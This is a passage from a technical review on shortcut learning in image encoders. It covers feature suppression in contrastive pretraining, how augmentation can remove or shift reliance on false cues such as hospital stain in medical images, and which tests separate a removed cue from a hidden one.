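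The easy cue does more damage if it stops the encoder from learning other features, an effect called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) demonstrated this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* with pairs of handwritten digits. They kept one digit at 20 × 20 pixels, enlarged the other, and pretrained with random crops. They then tested how well a linear probe recognised the small digit on its own. The table shows the probe's accuracy (%) at two settings of SimCLR's temperature τ.

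| Size of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 16.5 |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 16.6 |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 16.5 |

SimCLR's encoder was hardly better than an untrained network at recognising the small digit when the competing digit was at its largest and τ = 0.2. The lower temperature delayed the problem but didn't solve it. A large, easily recognised structure in a medical image might similarly keep an encoder from learning to recognise a small lesion, though this experiment can't show how often that happens.

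A second experiment tested a cue more like a hospital signature. Chen, Luo and Li gave ordinary images extra channels containing a random number that was the same at every pixel and in both views. A few bits were enough to damage the encoder, and on a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits stopped it from encoding the actual picture at all. Neither larger batches nor other contrastive losses prevented this. Distinguishing four hospitals takes only two bits, but 15 bits could distinguish about 33,000 slides. A tint or texture unique to each slide may therefore be a more dangerous shortcut in pretraining than the features shared by a whole hospital.

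The extra bits harmed a variational autoencoder much less, since it learns by rebuilding its input. Reconstruction may therefore be less prone to suppression, but if an encoder keeps both the disease and the false cue, a later classifier could still rely on the false cue.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains why the contrastive loss lets an encoder suppress features. With very many negatives, the loss is lowest when matching views have the same output and the outputs as a whole are evenly spread. If a single feature varies enough to fill the output space, an encoder can meet both conditions using that feature alone, and another encoder could reach the same minimum using a different feature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem avoids this ambiguity because it sets the number of output dimensions equal to the number of content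 variables, so one feature can't fill the output alone.

An encoder with a lower loss can be less useful. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to do better on colour but worse on shape and texture. A harder matching task, with a lower temperature or more similar negatives, improved performance on shape and texture but reduced it on colour.

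Their second theorem explains this trade-off and suggests a remedy for hospital signatures. If all the candidate images share a feature, that feature can't help the encoder find the match, and the best encoder suppresses it. Drawing each batch from a single hospital would therefore discourage the encoder from learning that hospital's stain. SPECTRA relies on the same principle by training on candidates that all share one stain and scanner. Unlike targeted augmentation, this approach doesn't require the designer to know which visual feature reveals the hospital.

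Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, changes the encoder's outputs instead of the images. It artificially lowers the similarity of matching views and raises that of non-matching views, which weakens whichever features the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. The training loss is the average of this harder loss and the ordinary one. On lung CT from COPDGene, a multi-centre study of chronic lung disease, the method improved predictions of how much air patients could breathe out in one second (R² rose from 0.566 to 0.615). At the same setting, accuracy for a breathlessness score stayed at 50.4%. The gain suggests that ordinary pretraining had neglected some useful features, but the experiment did not identify a false cue or test the model on data from an unseen hospital.

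### Fixing one shortcut and exposing another

A model that loses one shortcut may do worse on some patients because it relies more on another. Li and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that mitigating one shortcut in photographs increased reliance on a second. In their UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. *ExMap* (2024) gives the dataset's size as 4,000 images per class, so both cues should be misleading at once in only about 20 of the 8,000 images.

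*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation using a simplified linear model. Each feature has a strength s = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often it matches the label in training. The prediction is correct if the features pointing to the correct diagnosis have a greater total strength than those pointing to the wrong one. A cue that augmentation has fully randomised has zero strength, so it does not affect the prediction.

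Suppose a genuine sign of disease matches the label in 90% of training X-rays, a marker matches it in 80%, and the patient's positioning matches it in 95%. Their strengths are 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94. The table gives the totals for two kinds of patient in whom the genuine sign matches the label.

| Cues randomised in training | Only positioning misleads | Both cues mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | −2.13 |
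| Marker | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Positioning | 3.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Randomising only the marker turns a correct prediction into a wrong one for the first kind of patient, because the marker had been compensating for the misleading position. The worst total still improves, from −2.13 to −0.75, and Alavi proves that accuracy in the worst group never falls as augmentation covers more cues. Randomising only the positioning corrects both groups here, so it is better to start with the strongest cue.

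In this model, the weight on positioning doesn't increase when the marker loses its value. That depends on the cues varying independently among patients with the same diagnosis. In the two-hospital example, colour and sharpness don't vary independently, because both follow the hospital. A linear model could divide the hospital's strength of 1.39 between them, and after colour jitter the whole amount would shift to sharpness. The model would rely more on sharpness, but its total reliance on the hospital would stay the same.

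Alavi's simulations matched the predicted direction of change in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Deep networks trained on cat and dog photographs with four planted cues also showed the predicted pattern, but these networks were supervised and the images were not medical. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones. It adds that it is still unclear how to mitigate shortcuts when a model is pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned.

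### When randomising a cue does remove it

Augmentation can also remove a shortcut. If it makes the actual cue independent of the diagnosis, the cue has no value for prediction, and both Alavi's model and Gao and colleagues' theory of targeted augmentation give it a weight of zero. The clearest medical example is Tellez and colleagues' supervised tumour detector. Light stain jitter raised its performance at Utrecht from worse than guessing to excellent, and a model that still relied on the reversed colour cue could hardly have scored so well.

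Augmentation removes the cue only if it randomises it in every training image. Suppose colour matches the diagnosis in 80% of images and jitter fully randomises it in half of them. Colour then still matches in 65% of images, and the log-odds of a match fall from 1.39 to 0.62 rather than to zero. Weak jitter can also leave part of the cue if the hospitals' colours remain distinguishable.

The alteration must also preserve the diagnosis. Alavi calculates what share of alterations can be faulty. If a genuine sign matches 90% of labels and the one remaining false cue matches 80%, the limit is 12.5%. When at least that share of the training images lose or reverse the sign but keep their labels, as might happen when crops cut out a lesion, the false cue becomes at least as strong as the genuine sign. The limit rises to 50% if augmentation has randomised every false cue.

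An augmentation can also fail to alter the false cue it is meant to remove. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging*, trained supervised tumour classifiers on Camelyon17 and added noise mainly to regions that a second network scored as unimportant. Across four training methods, accuracy at the unseen hospital rose from 75.1–80.4% to 80.7–81.9%. They attribute the gain to greater reliance on relevant features and support this with maps of the regions that the second network scored highly. But stain colours the tumour as well as its surroundings, so the regions that received little noise still reveal the hospital. The final stage of training also used images without the noise, so the model could have relearned any background cue. The gain is evidence of better performance, but it doesn't establish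 that the model stopped using a false cue. Stain jitter, which alters the suspected cue directly, scored higher on the same benchmark in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though with a different training procedure.

### Tests that separate removal from hiding

Five kinds of test are more informative than a single accuracy score, and each has a different blind spot.

| Test | Method | What it can miss |
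|---|---|---|
| Reversed association | Test where the link between cue and disease is absent or reversed | Other cues whose link stays the same |
| Subgroups | Compare accuracy for each combination of cue and diagnosis | Cues that nobody recorded; differences in small groups |
| Planted cue | Add a mark that predicts disease in training, then break the link | Natural cues that are subtler than the mark |
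| Erased or swapped cue | Edit only the cue and see whether the prediction changes | Other cues; effects of the editing itself |
| Probe | Try to predict the cue from the encoder's output | Whether the diagnosis depends on the cue |

Subgroup results can expose a shortcut even when the test data have the same link between the false cue and the diagnosis as the training data. The model that only recognises hospitals A and B has an AUROC of 0.80 on their pooled images, but 0.50 within each hospital, where it gives every patient the same score. The most informative subgroups are often small, which makes their results imprecise. With 20 patients and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

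Some shortcuts don't depend on the hospital. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors inserted to treat it, and a classifier can learn to recognise the drain at any hospital. Reversing the link between hospital and diagnosis in the test data would not reveal this shortcut, but comparing the classifier's results on patients with and without a drain would. Crude but genuine markers of disease are even harder to classify as false cues. Fedorov and colleagues suspected their brain-scan models of using one such marker, ventricle size.

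Editing a cue gives the most direct evidence of its effect on a prediction, provided the edit changes nothing else. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses UrbanCars for this reason. Its images are composites, so the researchers can replace the background while keeping the same car in the same position, or remove the object and restore the background behind it. They can also change both cues together, which guards against one substituting for the other. Medical images seldom come in layers, so erasing a marker from an X-ray means inventing the pixels underneath, and the model may respond to those new pixels. The random patches in the COVID-19 study served as a control for this kind of effect.

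A probe can show that a cue is present in a model's features, but a classifier may not use that cue, as in Shen and colleagues' theory. A linear probe can also miss information that a fine-tuned network could extract. De Jong and colleagues traced errors to images from the same hospital, which indicates that hospital information influenced the predictions. They also found that encoders that identified the cancer type more accurately tended to identify the hospital more accurately, and they question whether the cancer-type accuracy would carry over to new hospitals.

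A drop in accuracy after a cue is removed can also be ambiguous. If hospital and diagnosis are linked in the test data, as in the TCGA set on which SPECTRA's scores fell, accuracy may have dropped because the model lost the shortcut or because it lost useful biological information. Testing the same model on data without that link helps to tell which, because losing biological information still lowers accuracy there, while losing the shortcut does not.

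In a self-supervised model, a planted cue can also show at which stage of training augmentation works. Researchers could add a faint texture to 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones, then pretrain one encoder with an augmentation that randomises the texture and another without it. They would train the same type of classifier on each encoder, using images in which the texture is still linked to disease and leaving out that augmentation. They would then test both classifiers with the link intact, absent and reversed. If the three scores are close together for the encoder pretrained with the augmentation, but a probe can still detect the texture, augmentation has reduced the classifier's use of the cue without erasing it. If the scores remain far apart, the classifier is still using the texture, even if the model is robust to noise or recolouring.
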